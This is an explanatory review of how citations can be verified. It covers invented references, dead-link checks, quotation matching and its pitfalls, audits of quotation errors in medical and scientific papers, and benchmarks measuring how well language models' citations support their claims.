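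The true number is probably much higher. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could include an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching by title. For August 2025 alone, they estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central, the archive the audit drew its papers from. That is twice what the audit found in more than three years. Their figure could be too high if something other than invention has made references harder to match since 2022, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

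Neither method identifies who or what invented a given reference. Topaz and colleagues mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) as possible sources.

### Checking a web link

Many of the sources chatbots cite are web pages with no DOI. A program can check one by requesting its address and reading the status code the server returns, such as 404 for a page it can't find. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none.

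Rao and colleagues tested ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier, all with web search. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, and between 3% and 13% had no archived copy either. A search tool therefore doesn't stop a model from inventing addresses. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models invented them. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, so the agent probably found them through an outdated search index. However, the archive is incomplete, and some links that the researchers counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that it never saved.

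Dead links in a model's citations are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two.

### Matching a quotation

Once a program has the source text, it can check a quotation by searching the text for that string of characters. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a check of 5,427,588 quotations that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals. In the strictest version, which requires every character to match, 90.12% passed. Some of the failures were correct quotations that contained quotation marks, because the database put a backslash before every quotation mark in the source.

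Programs avoid many such failures by normalizing both texts before comparing them. They convert capitals to lower case, reduce each run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and replace variants of the same symbol with one standard form. They can also allow ellipses by checking that the words on either side appear in the source in the right order.

How much normalization helps depends on the model. In the test on clinical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues found that 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched exactly and the rest matched after normalization. Of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalization. The remaining 31% failed even with ellipses allowed.

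Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, examined the failures more closely. They gave six models articles relevant to 67 veterinary questions and asked them to support each claim with an excerpt and the numbers of the lines it came from. A program checked whether the excerpt appeared on those lines. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, accurate paraphrases and fabrications. The table gives the percentage of excerpts that pass as the standard becomes looser. The last two columns also allow ellipses.

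| Model | Exact match | Allowing formatting differences | Allowing accurate paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 62.1 | 85.5 |

Five of the six models fabricated very few excerpts. The exception, Mistral Small 4, fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts and paraphrased about 23%. Most of GPT-5.4's failures came from shortening quotations with ellipses. The exact-match rate alone would therefore make most of these models look less reliable than they are.

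But a string search can't tell an accurate paraphrase from a fabrication, so Kartáč and colleagues used a model for that step. Its labels matched theirs on 89 of 100 excerpts, so the small differences in the last column may not be meaningful.

### Approximate matching and the missing "not"

A program can also accept quotations that are merely close to the source. A common measure of closeness is the ratio

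$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of words that match, in order, and *T* is the total number of words in the two passages. Identical passages score 1 and passages with no words in common score 0.

Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "The treatment did not reduce mortality in patients over sixty years old", and a model quotes it without the word "not". All 11 words of the quotation match words in the 12-word original. The similarity ratio, which is twice the number of matching words divided by the total words in both sentences, is 22/23, or 0.96, even though the quotation means the opposite of the original.

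Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. If a sentence has *n* words and the model drops one, the ratio is (2*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 1), which approaches 1 as the sentence gets longer. For a sentence of 50 words, it is 0.99. The measure gives "not" the same weight as "the", so a threshold low enough to allow a missing "the" will also allow a missing "not". A program could reject any near match whose differing words include a negation or a number, but it would still miss changes such as "some" to "most" unless someone had listed them.

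OpenNovelty, a system that helps reviewers judge whether a scientific paper's claims are new, uses approximate matching. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OPENNOVELTY*, explain that a language model compares the paper with earlier work and decides whether the earlier work refutes a claim of novelty. If it decides that it does, it must quote both papers. A program then looks for each quotation in the source by means of shorter pieces called anchors and calculates a confidence score:

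$$\text{confidence} = 0.7\,\bar{c} + 0.3\,h$$

An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of it matches the source. The term *h* is the proportion of anchors that are hits, and *c̄* is the average proportion of each hit that matches. The program halves the score if the hits are too far apart in the source, then accepts the quotation if the score exceeds 0.6.

The quotation without "not" would also pass this test. If it counts as a single anchor and only its longest unbroken run of matching words counts as a match (the eight words from "reduce" to "old"), then *c̄* is 8/11, *h* is 1, and the score is about 0.81.

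OpenNovelty's rule for failed quotations is stricter. If the model concludes that earlier work refutes a claim but the program can't verify the quotations, the system changes the verdict to "cannot refute". Zhang, Tan and colleagues accept that this will hide some correct refutations, because they think a false accusation does authors more harm than a missed one. This is a sensible use of a quote check, since a refutation counts only if a reader can look up the evidence. But the rule can't catch cases where the model overlooks an earlier paper that made the same claim, because the model can conclude that a claim is new without quoting anything.

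Stricter matching would catch the missing "not" in this example, but a model can reverse the meaning without changing a word. If it starts its quotation after "not", the remaining words, "reduce mortality in patients over sixty years old", match the source exactly. If it writes "The treatment did ... reduce mortality", a simple rule that allows ellipses will accept that too.

### Letting software copy the passage

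Approximate matching is safer for finding a passage than for approving a quotation. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses it to find the source passage that a model's output corresponds to. It allows changes of up to 15% of the selected text's length, to a maximum of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Under that rule, a seven-word quotation can drop a "not" and still match. But once the program has found the passage, it can show the reader the source's own wording, including the "not".

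Matt Yeung's "deterministic quoting" goes further because the model never writes the quotation. As Willison (2024) explains in *Deterministic Quoting*, the system gives each retrieved passage a unique reference, and the model puts that reference in its answer where the quotation should go. Ordinary software then looks up the passage in a database and inserts it in a different visual style, so that the reader can tell it from generated text. Anthropic's Citations API, for developers who build on Claude, is similar. The developer supplies the documents, the model points to passages in them, and the software returns the text of those passages.

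This prevents misquotation if the stored text is correct. It can also make misleading cuts harder. In the drug A example, software that copied whole sentences would have shown the reader the words "but not in older patients", which the model's quotation left out. It wouldn't have helped if the report had put that exception in the next sentence and the model hadn't selected that sentence.

As Willison notes, the model can still quote a misleading passage or include invented details in the text around it. The system also needs the source text to copy from, so it can't supply a quotation for something the model learned in training.

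### Missing, altered and retracted sources

Many journals let anyone see a paper's title and abstract but charge for the rest, so a program can confirm that the paper exists but can't check a quotation from its results section. Publishers also block programs from pages that people can open. In one of Rao and colleagues' experiments, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links, depending on the model, returned the code for "access forbidden", mostly on academic publishers' sites. When they opened a sample of links that their tool couldn't classify in a real browser, 89% were working or merely blocked. A program should report quotations and links it can't access as unchecked, because counting them as failures would penalize models for citing journals.

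Even when a program can retrieve a document, it may extract the wrong text. Software that reads scanned pages mistakes one letter for another, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues warn that extracting text from PDFs is unreliable for equations, symbols and subscripts. Under OpenNovelty's rule, a badly extracted passage could change a correct refutation to "cannot refute".

Speech is harder still, because an official record and an automatic transcript of the same speech often word it differently. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) uses approximate matching to find a few likely passages and a language model to choose between them. This improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points on quotations that didn't match exactly, though the model's choice reintroduces judgement. For exact quotations, McCammon recommends not using a model.

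Sources also change. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A page that still opens may no longer contain the sentence a model quoted from it. Papers often exist as a preprint, a journal article and a corrected article, and a quotation from one may be missing from another. A failed match might then mean only that the program checked a different version. The best protection is for the system to save a dated copy of what the model read and check the quotation against it.

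A retracted paper passes both checks, since it still exists and still contains the quoted words. A program can also check for retractions by looking up the same DOI it used to confirm that the paper exists in the Retraction Watch database, a large list of retracted papers that Crossref made freely available in 2023. But it can't tell whether the reason for the retraction affects the particular result the model cited.

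## How often do scientists' citations fail to support their claims?

A program can confirm that a reference exists and that its details are correct, but the cited work may still not say what the author claims. Researchers who study scientific writing call this a quotation error, even though the author has usually paraphrased the source and left no quoted words to search for. They distinguish it from mistakes such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number, which make a source harder to find but don't misrepresent it.

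Researchers have audited published papers for quotation errors since the 1980s, mostly in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 of these audits and estimated that about one citation in six has an error and that about half of these errors are serious.

### How an audit works

Auditors choose some journals and take a random sample of citations, usually by drawing references from the lists at the ends of papers and then finding the sentences that cite them. They compare each cited work with what the sentence claims. In the better audits, two specialists in the field make this comparison independently and then discuss any disagreements.

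Most auditors grade an error as major if the source doesn't support the claim at all, and minor if the claim is inaccurate but the source still broadly agrees with it. De Lacey and colleagues used similar grades in 1985, in what was probably the first audit. They found papers making strong claims about Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, while citing sources that never mentioned it, and graded these errors major. Another paper referred to "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which is a minor error.

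*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives further examples. One paper cited an article about treating esophageal cancer as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of getting it, a major error because the article didn't discuss causes. Another paper said researchers had found no association between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, but its source had found this only for breast cancer. Mogull classes that error as minor, although it is the same kind of mistake as the answer about drug A that left out the age limit, and it could mislead anyone interested in a different cancer. The grade measures how far the claim is from the source, not how much the error matters. In Baethge's 2020 audit of psychiatric papers, 21% of the wrong citations were highly important to the citing paper's message, and only 5% were negligible.

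Because grading takes judgement, some auditors also report how well their raters agreed. The simple percentage of agreement is too generous, since most citations are sound and two raters who passed nearly everything would agree most of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of citations the raters agreed on, and $p_e$ is the proportion they would have agreed on by chance, given how often each found an error. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

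Only seven of the 46 audits reported kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It averaged 0.73, which researchers conventionally regard as good. Suppose two raters each reject 17 of the same 100 citations. They would agree on about 72 citations by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92. Both would reject the same 13 or so, and each would reject about four that the other accepted.

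Raters seem to agree much less about minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) found only one audit that calculated kappa separately for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

### Error rates in medicine

The audits that Baethge and Jergas combined covered 32,074 citations, in papers published between 1984 and 2022. The overall error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval: 14.1% to 20.0%). The rate was 8.0% for major errors and 7.8% for minor ones.

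That confidence interval is for the average, and individual audits varied far more. The 95% prediction interval, the range where the error rate in a new sample of medical papers would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular journal or specialty.

Error rates have not measurably improved in about forty years, although researchers have been publicizing the problem since 1985. Journals with higher impact factors (more citations per article) had slightly lower error rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so a journal's prestige is not much help to a reader.

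The total also includes secondary citations, where a paper cites a review article for a finding that the review took from someone else's study. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of secondary citations at 5.3%. These citations credit the wrong people, and readers have to follow another reference to reach the data. But a review that states the finding does support the claim, so it makes sense to exclude secondary citations when measuring whether sources support claims. Mogull excluded them as far as the data allowed and estimated an error rate of 14.5% from 15 audits.

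### Counting references or counting citations

In 2015, Jergas and Baethge estimated the error rate at 25.4%. Nearly all of the drop in the estimate over the next ten years comes from dividing the errors by a different total, not from papers becoming more accurate.

A paper lists each reference once but may cite it several times, for a different claim each time. In the audits that reported both numbers, papers cited each reference 1.56 times on average. Suppose auditors take 100 references, check all 156 sentences that cite them, and find 25 errors. Dividing the errors by references gives 25%, while dividing by citations gives 16%. Many audits divided by references but called the result a percentage of citations. When Baethge and Jergas applied their newer method to the 28 audits from 2015, the estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. Mogull's data show the same effect. He counted 804 errors among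 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241, but estimated that those references accounted for 5,535 citations, which gives his figure of 14.5%.

The lower figures are better estimates of how often a citation is wrong, but they depend partly on estimated citation counts. For 22 of the 46 audits, Baethge and Jergas knew only the number of references, so they estimated the number of citations using an average of 1.56 per reference. This adjustment works if the auditors checked every sentence that cited a reference and counted every error. If they checked only one sentence per reference, it makes the error rate too low. Mogull found that one audit had used only the first citation of each reference, four others had recorded only the worst error for each reference, and another four didn't explain how they chose what to count.

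The results suggest that the adjustment goes too far. The 22 adjusted audits averaged an error rate of 12.7%, while the other 24 averaged 21.5%. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the adjustment gives about 20%, close to the rate in the other audits. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the true rate could well be closer to one in five than one in six. Baethge and Jergas also think their figure is more likely too low than too high.

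### Audits outside medicine

*Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 random citations in *Science*, *Nature*, *Science Advances*, *Nature Communications* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and found an error rate of 25%. These journals are among the most prestigious in science, so the result looks worse than the one for medicine.

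However, Times Higher Education reported that about half of the errors were citations that Smith and Cumberledge considered impossible to substantiate. For example, a paper might say only that its methods were the same as in an earlier paper, which can't show what the later researchers did. This leaves the methods poorly described, but it doesn't misrepresent the earlier paper. Citations impossible to substantiate made up 12.9% of all citations. In another 8.5%, the source failed to support the claim, and in 3.6% it supported the general point but the citing paper had made a minor error. Counting only these last two groups, the error rate would be about 12%.

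Cumberledge, Smith and a third researcher later audited five leading history journals and found that 24.27% of citations didn't substantiate the claims they were attached to, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. Two of the same people judged both the science and history samples, so the similarity between the results is weaker evidence than it seems. Brewin (2023) notes in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* that systematic audits are rare in psychology, although researchers who traced how others cited particular articles found a lot of misquotation.

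Studies that trace the citations of a single article can find very high error rates. Stang and colleagues examined citations of a commentary that criticized a scale for rating the quality of medical studies. Of the papers that cited the commentary indirectly, 98% presented it as supporting the scale. But researchers may choose an article because they have already noticed people misquoting it, so Baethge and Jergas excluded single-article studies from their average.

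### Asking the cited authors

Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, surveyed researchers across many fields. They collected citations from open-access journals, removed self-citations, and emailed 127,928 authors whose papers had been cited. They showed each author one paragraph that cited their work and asked questions about it. They received 2,648 responses.

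Of those authors, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and Wakeling and colleagues treat this as the rate of quotation errors. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences between fields weren't statistically significant. One author, who had written about how certain immune cells clear debris, complained that the citing paper didn't mention that this happens only in young settings. Another thought someone had cited their paper only because its title contained the word "transporter".

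Researchers know better than anyone what their own papers found, but they also have an interest in how others present those findings. Only about 2% of those invited to the survey took part, which Wakeling and colleagues attribute mainly to spam filters. If researchers with a grievance were more likely to reply, the survey overstates the error rate.

The survey measured the share of citations that are wrong, but *Science* reported it under a headline about one in six papers mischaracterizing work they cite, which Information for Practice's *‘Lazy’ authors?* (2025) reproduces. If 16.6% of citations are wrong and errors are independent, a paper with only ten citations has an 84% chance of containing at least one error. Errors probably cluster in careless papers, which would lower that figure, but the share of papers affected must still be far higher than one in six. Holden Thorp, the editor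 of *Science*, more accurately gave the figure as 17% of citations in a speech that Schneider (2025) quotes in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*.

### Why the rates vary

Wakeling and colleagues suspect that audits reach different totals mainly because auditors have different standards. Their own respondents certainly did. About a quarter thought the citing paper had oversimplified their work, but 43.7% of those still considered the citation appropriate. Results for serious errors should then be more consistent than the totals, and they are:

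| Source | Citations | Wrong in any way | No support at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | 32,074 | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Mogull | 5,535 (estimated) | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Smith and Cumberledge | 250 | 25% | 8.5% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 | 16.6% | 8.1% |

The last column combines slightly different categories. For the survey, it gives the share of authors who said their article was unrelated to the claim (6.5%) or contradicted it (1.6%). The two medical reviews also share many audits, and 250 citations is a small sample. Even so, specialists checking other people's papers and authors judging citations of their own work reached nearly the same figure. A reasonable estimate is that one citation in twelve has no support from its source.

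Error rates also differ between journals, so different standards can't explain all the variation. Mogull compares two audits of orthopedic journals from around the same time, which reported error rates of 38% and 20%. Two journals were in both samples, and their results nearly matched: 22.8% and 20.0% for one journal, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other. The two teams apparently applied similar standards, but the team that reported 38% had also sampled journals with many more errors.

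### What this means for automatic checking

Almost all of these references would pass an existence check. In the audit of biomedical papers that CIDRAP described, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. Citations that their source doesn't support at all are nearly 2,000 times as common. Even if the audit found only one in a hundred of the fabricated references, unsupported citations would outnumber fabricated ones by about twenty to one. A tool that only looks up references will therefore miss nearly all serious errors in published papers. The balance is different for references that a model writes from memory, because many of those don't exist.

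Peer review doesn't remove these errors, since most of the audited papers had already been through it. Brewin considers it unrealistic to expect reviewers and editors to have the time and breadth of knowledge to catch every mistake. Checking citations is slow, partly because papers seldom give page numbers. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that one reference he and Smith checked was to an old 1,000-page medical textbook. Few people correct the errors after publication. In the survey, 46.4% of authors had seen inappropriate citations of their work and done nothing, and only 11.3% had ever taken action. Some pointed out that a wrong citation still adds to the cited author's citation count.

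Nearly half of the citations in the survey gave background, and authors were less likely to find these appropriate than citations about methods or ideas that the new work built on. A model that takes a claim from a paper's introduction may therefore repeat the paper's error about someone else's work, so it is safer to cite a paper for its own results.

A program that judges whether a citation supports a claim needs human judgements to learn from or be tested against. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature* (2024), which tests language models on this task, takes its three labels from earlier audits: fully substantiated, partially substantiated and unsubstantiated. Human raters agree fairly well overall, so a program that often disagrees with them about completely unsupported claims is probably making mistakes. When it disagrees with one rater about a minor error, the reason may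 be that raters themselves differ on such errors.

Whoever builds such a program also has to decide how strict it should be. Only 62.4% of the authors in the survey said that their article fully supported the claim, and another 29.5% said that it partially did. If those answers are typical, in a paper with 50 citations, a program that required full support would flag about 19. It would flag about eight if it were limited to citations that the cited authors considered inappropriate, and about four if it were limited to unrelated or contradictory sources.

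## How often do models' citations support their claims?

Auditors of medical papers find problems with about one citation in six. To calculate a similar rate for a model, researchers must first decide what to count, because a chatbot may cite a source after every sentence, once per paragraph or not at all. Reported failure rates range from about 1% of claims to more than 75% of citations, largely because studies count different things.

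### Scoring a short answer

Most scoring methods build on the "according to the source" test from Rashkin and colleagues, who called their standard "attributable to identified sources". Raters need to know the conversation around a statement and when the model made it. A biography that dates George Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if the model wrote that in 2021, but not if it did so in 2010.

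The standard allows some reasoning, which makes certain cases hard to judge. Suppose a source gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the model answers that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions. Careful raters could disagree about whether the source is enough to support the answer.

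*Attributed Question Answering* used the standard to test systems on short factual questions. Each system had to give an answer and one paragraph from Wikipedia to back it up. Five raters judged each pair, and a system's score was the share of its answers for which most raters found full support. The best system that searched before answering scored 65.5%, while the best one that answered from memory and then searched for a paragraph scored 55.6%.

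The ranking reversed when a program compared the same systems' answers with a list of reference answers. The system that searched first matched the list 41.1% of the time, and the one that answered from memory matched it 49.5% of the time. These figures are a rough guide to accuracy because some of the reference answers were out of date or left out other valid answers. They still suggest that one system can answer more accurately than another while giving weaker evidence for its answers.

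### Citation recall and precision

A longer answer contains several claims and citations, so it needs more than one verdict. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores such answers with two measures.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as a failure. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. Write *C* for the set of passages that sentence *s* cites, and let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *P* support the sentence and 0 if they don't. A citation *c* is irrelevant if

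$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

The citation alone doesn't fully support the sentence, but the other citations together do. If all the citations together don't fully support the sentence, none of them counts towards precision.

Here is an invented answer about drug A:

| Sentence | Citations | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A lowers blood pressure in patients under 60 and gives one in ten a headache. | Trial report, safety report, news story about the manufacturer | Yes | 2 of 3 |
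| Patients take it once a day. | Patient leaflet | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It costs less than drug B. | Price list for drug A only | No | 0 of 1 |
| Doctors prescribe it widely. | None | No | None to count |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. In the first sentence, the trial report covers blood pressure and the safety report covers headaches. Both count because the sentence needs them together, but the news story adds no support and doesn't count.

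The rule for precision can lower a model's score for adding a good source. If the model also cited a second safety report with the same headache figure, the sentence would no longer depend on either safety report, so both would count as irrelevant, and precision for the whole answer would fall from 60% to 33%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment model they use for these decisions can't detect partial support, and that this lowers the precision score.

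*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) avoided the problem by using human raters, who could mark a citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gives partial support counts if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and none does so alone. Under that rule, both safety reports would count.

Neither measure shows whether the answer is good. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect scores on both by copying out the top search result and citing it. ALCE therefore also scores whether the answer is correct and reads naturally.

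### Early results

When given five retrieved passages, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, which mostly ask how or why something happens. When it answered the Reddit questions from memory and software attached passages afterwards, recall was only 15.5%, although the answers contained more of the correct points. Gao and colleagues read some of these answers and found that they were often right but resembled nothing in the retrieved passages. The same pattern appears in *Attributed Question Answering*, and it counts against systems that write first and look for sources later.

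Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected answers to 1,450 queries in early 2023 and had 34 people evaluate them. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious.

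In one example, the answer credits the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cites is about Webb's first confirmation that such a planet exists, which is a much smaller achievement. The page is real, recent and on the right subject, so someone who knew little astronomy would probably accept the claim.

The answers that raters found most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some engines copied sentences from web pages. The pages supported the copied sentences, but those sentences often had little to do with the question.

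In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated audit of the web pages that models cite in answers to medical questions. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the audit found that sources with working links didn't always fully support the answers, even for models that retrieved documents. Later papers report its main result differently. Zhang and colleagues, who tested models on clinical guidelines, say that half or more of the responses lacked full support, as judged by a model. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) say that 50–90% of the citations lacked full support, as judged by human annotators.

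It matters a great deal which version is right, because a response fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. If a response contains ten statements and errors are independent, about half of all responses will fail when only 7% of statements are unsupported. Models may therefore be citing fairly carefully even if half of their responses fail, but not if half of their citations do. Zhang and colleagues' version fits better with the title of the SourceCheckup paper, which describes the method as automated.

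### Genuine quotations that leave something out

Zhang and colleagues separated the failures that a program can catch from those that need judgement. They tested fourteen models on questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a direct question, one about a particular patient, and one about how to explain something to a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the relevant guideline sections once, so that all the models would read the same text. The researchers instructed the models to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. These conditions favoured the models, because the text they were given nearly always contained the answer.

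Claude Opus 5 wrote 658 sentences that asserted something clinical, each counted as one claim. It attached at least one genuine quotation to 645 of them (98.0%). DeepSeek V4 Flash, acting as judge, rated 244 of the 658 claims (37.1%) as fully supported by their quotations. It rated nearly all the others as partially supported and only two as unsupported.

The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims. The last two columns give results from further tests.

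| Model | Genuine quotation attached | Quotations give full support | Full support after searching the sections | Full support with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
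| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 would score almost the same on a quote check, but GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported more than twice the share of claims that Kimi K3's did. The check is useful for finding models like GPT-4.1 mini, which often failed to attach a genuine quotation, but it shows very little about how well the models that pass support their claims.

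Across all fourteen models, 3,145 claims had a genuine quotation but weren't fully supported. Of these, 2,725 (87%) contained a detail that the quotation didn't. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Another 293 claims stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did, such as by turning "should" into "must". The remaining 127 either extended a finding to too broad a group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

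Claude Opus 5 writes long sentences, which have more details to support. More than half of its claims with genuine quotations had at least 35 words, and only 28.1% of those had full support, compared with 59.3% of claims under 25 words. Sentence length explains only a little of the gap between models, however. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of these claims would have had full support, compared with GPT-5.4's 77%.

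The missing details were usually in the text that the model had read. The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to search that text for each missing detail, and a program confirmed that the passages DeepSeek returned appeared there. With these passages counted, 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had full support. The program could check only the wording, so this figure depends on DeepSeek's judgement that each passage filled the gap. The search also left out the 54 claims with other faults, such as exaggerated recommendations. Even so, the result suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly took its details from the guideline, rather than making them up, but quoted only part of the text it relied on.

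Part of the problem was the prompt, which had asked for short quotations. When the researchers asked for a quotation that supported every point in the claim, the quotations became about 27% longer. Among claims with a genuine quotation, the share that were fully supported rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims that were fully supported rose to 54.0%. GPT-4.1 mini did worse overall because it attached genuine quotations to even fewer claims.

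The 37.1% is the lowest result from three runs with the original prompt; the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. Two other model judges, applied to the first run, found full support for 39% and 30% of the claims with genuine quotations, compared with DeepSeek's 38%. These variations don't change the main result, but a five-point difference between two models in this test may not be real.

A quotation that leaves out the 12 weeks is more a nuisance than a danger if the clinician notices the omission and opens the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to save her from doing. If she checks only that the drug and dose match, she is trusting the model about when to start treatment.

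### Long reports that draw on many pages

Answering a question from a few guideline sections is much easier than writing a report from dozens of web pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested fourteen models as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. A program without a language model extracted each sentence and the links attached to it. For each pair of sentence and link, the researchers then tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. Model judges decided the last two. These are the results for eight of the models, in percent:

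| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For most of the fourteen models, the cited pages failed to support the facts in at least four out of ten sentences. Someone who clicked on a few citations might still reasonably conclude that a model's report was well sourced, because the pages were mostly real and about the right subject. For twelve of the models, more than 94% of the links worked.

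Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could use its search tools. The cited pages supported the facts in 78.6% of GPT-5.4's citations with a limit of two uses, 45.9% with a limit of ten, and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less over the same range, from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every limit, the links generally still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers believe that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the pages accumulate.

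That explanation is plausible, but the scoring method may have caused some of the drop. It compares a sentence with each cited page separately. If a sentence combines a fact from one page with a fact from another and cites both, both citations fail, even though the pages together fully support the sentence. ALCE would have counted it as supported. An agent that has read more pages probably writes more sentences of this kind, so its score would drop even if it cited just as carefully.

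Other scoring choices also lower the scores. A citation fails if the page contradicts the fact or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. The low scores therefore don't mean that the reports were full of false statements, although the paper calls the measure "factual accuracy". A citation at the end of a passage also counts for all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph needs each cited page to support a whole paragraph.

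The judge that checked topic saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the judge that checked facts, but it describes both as working from the same retrieved content. If the limit applied to both, a fact that appeared only after that point on a page would count as missing.

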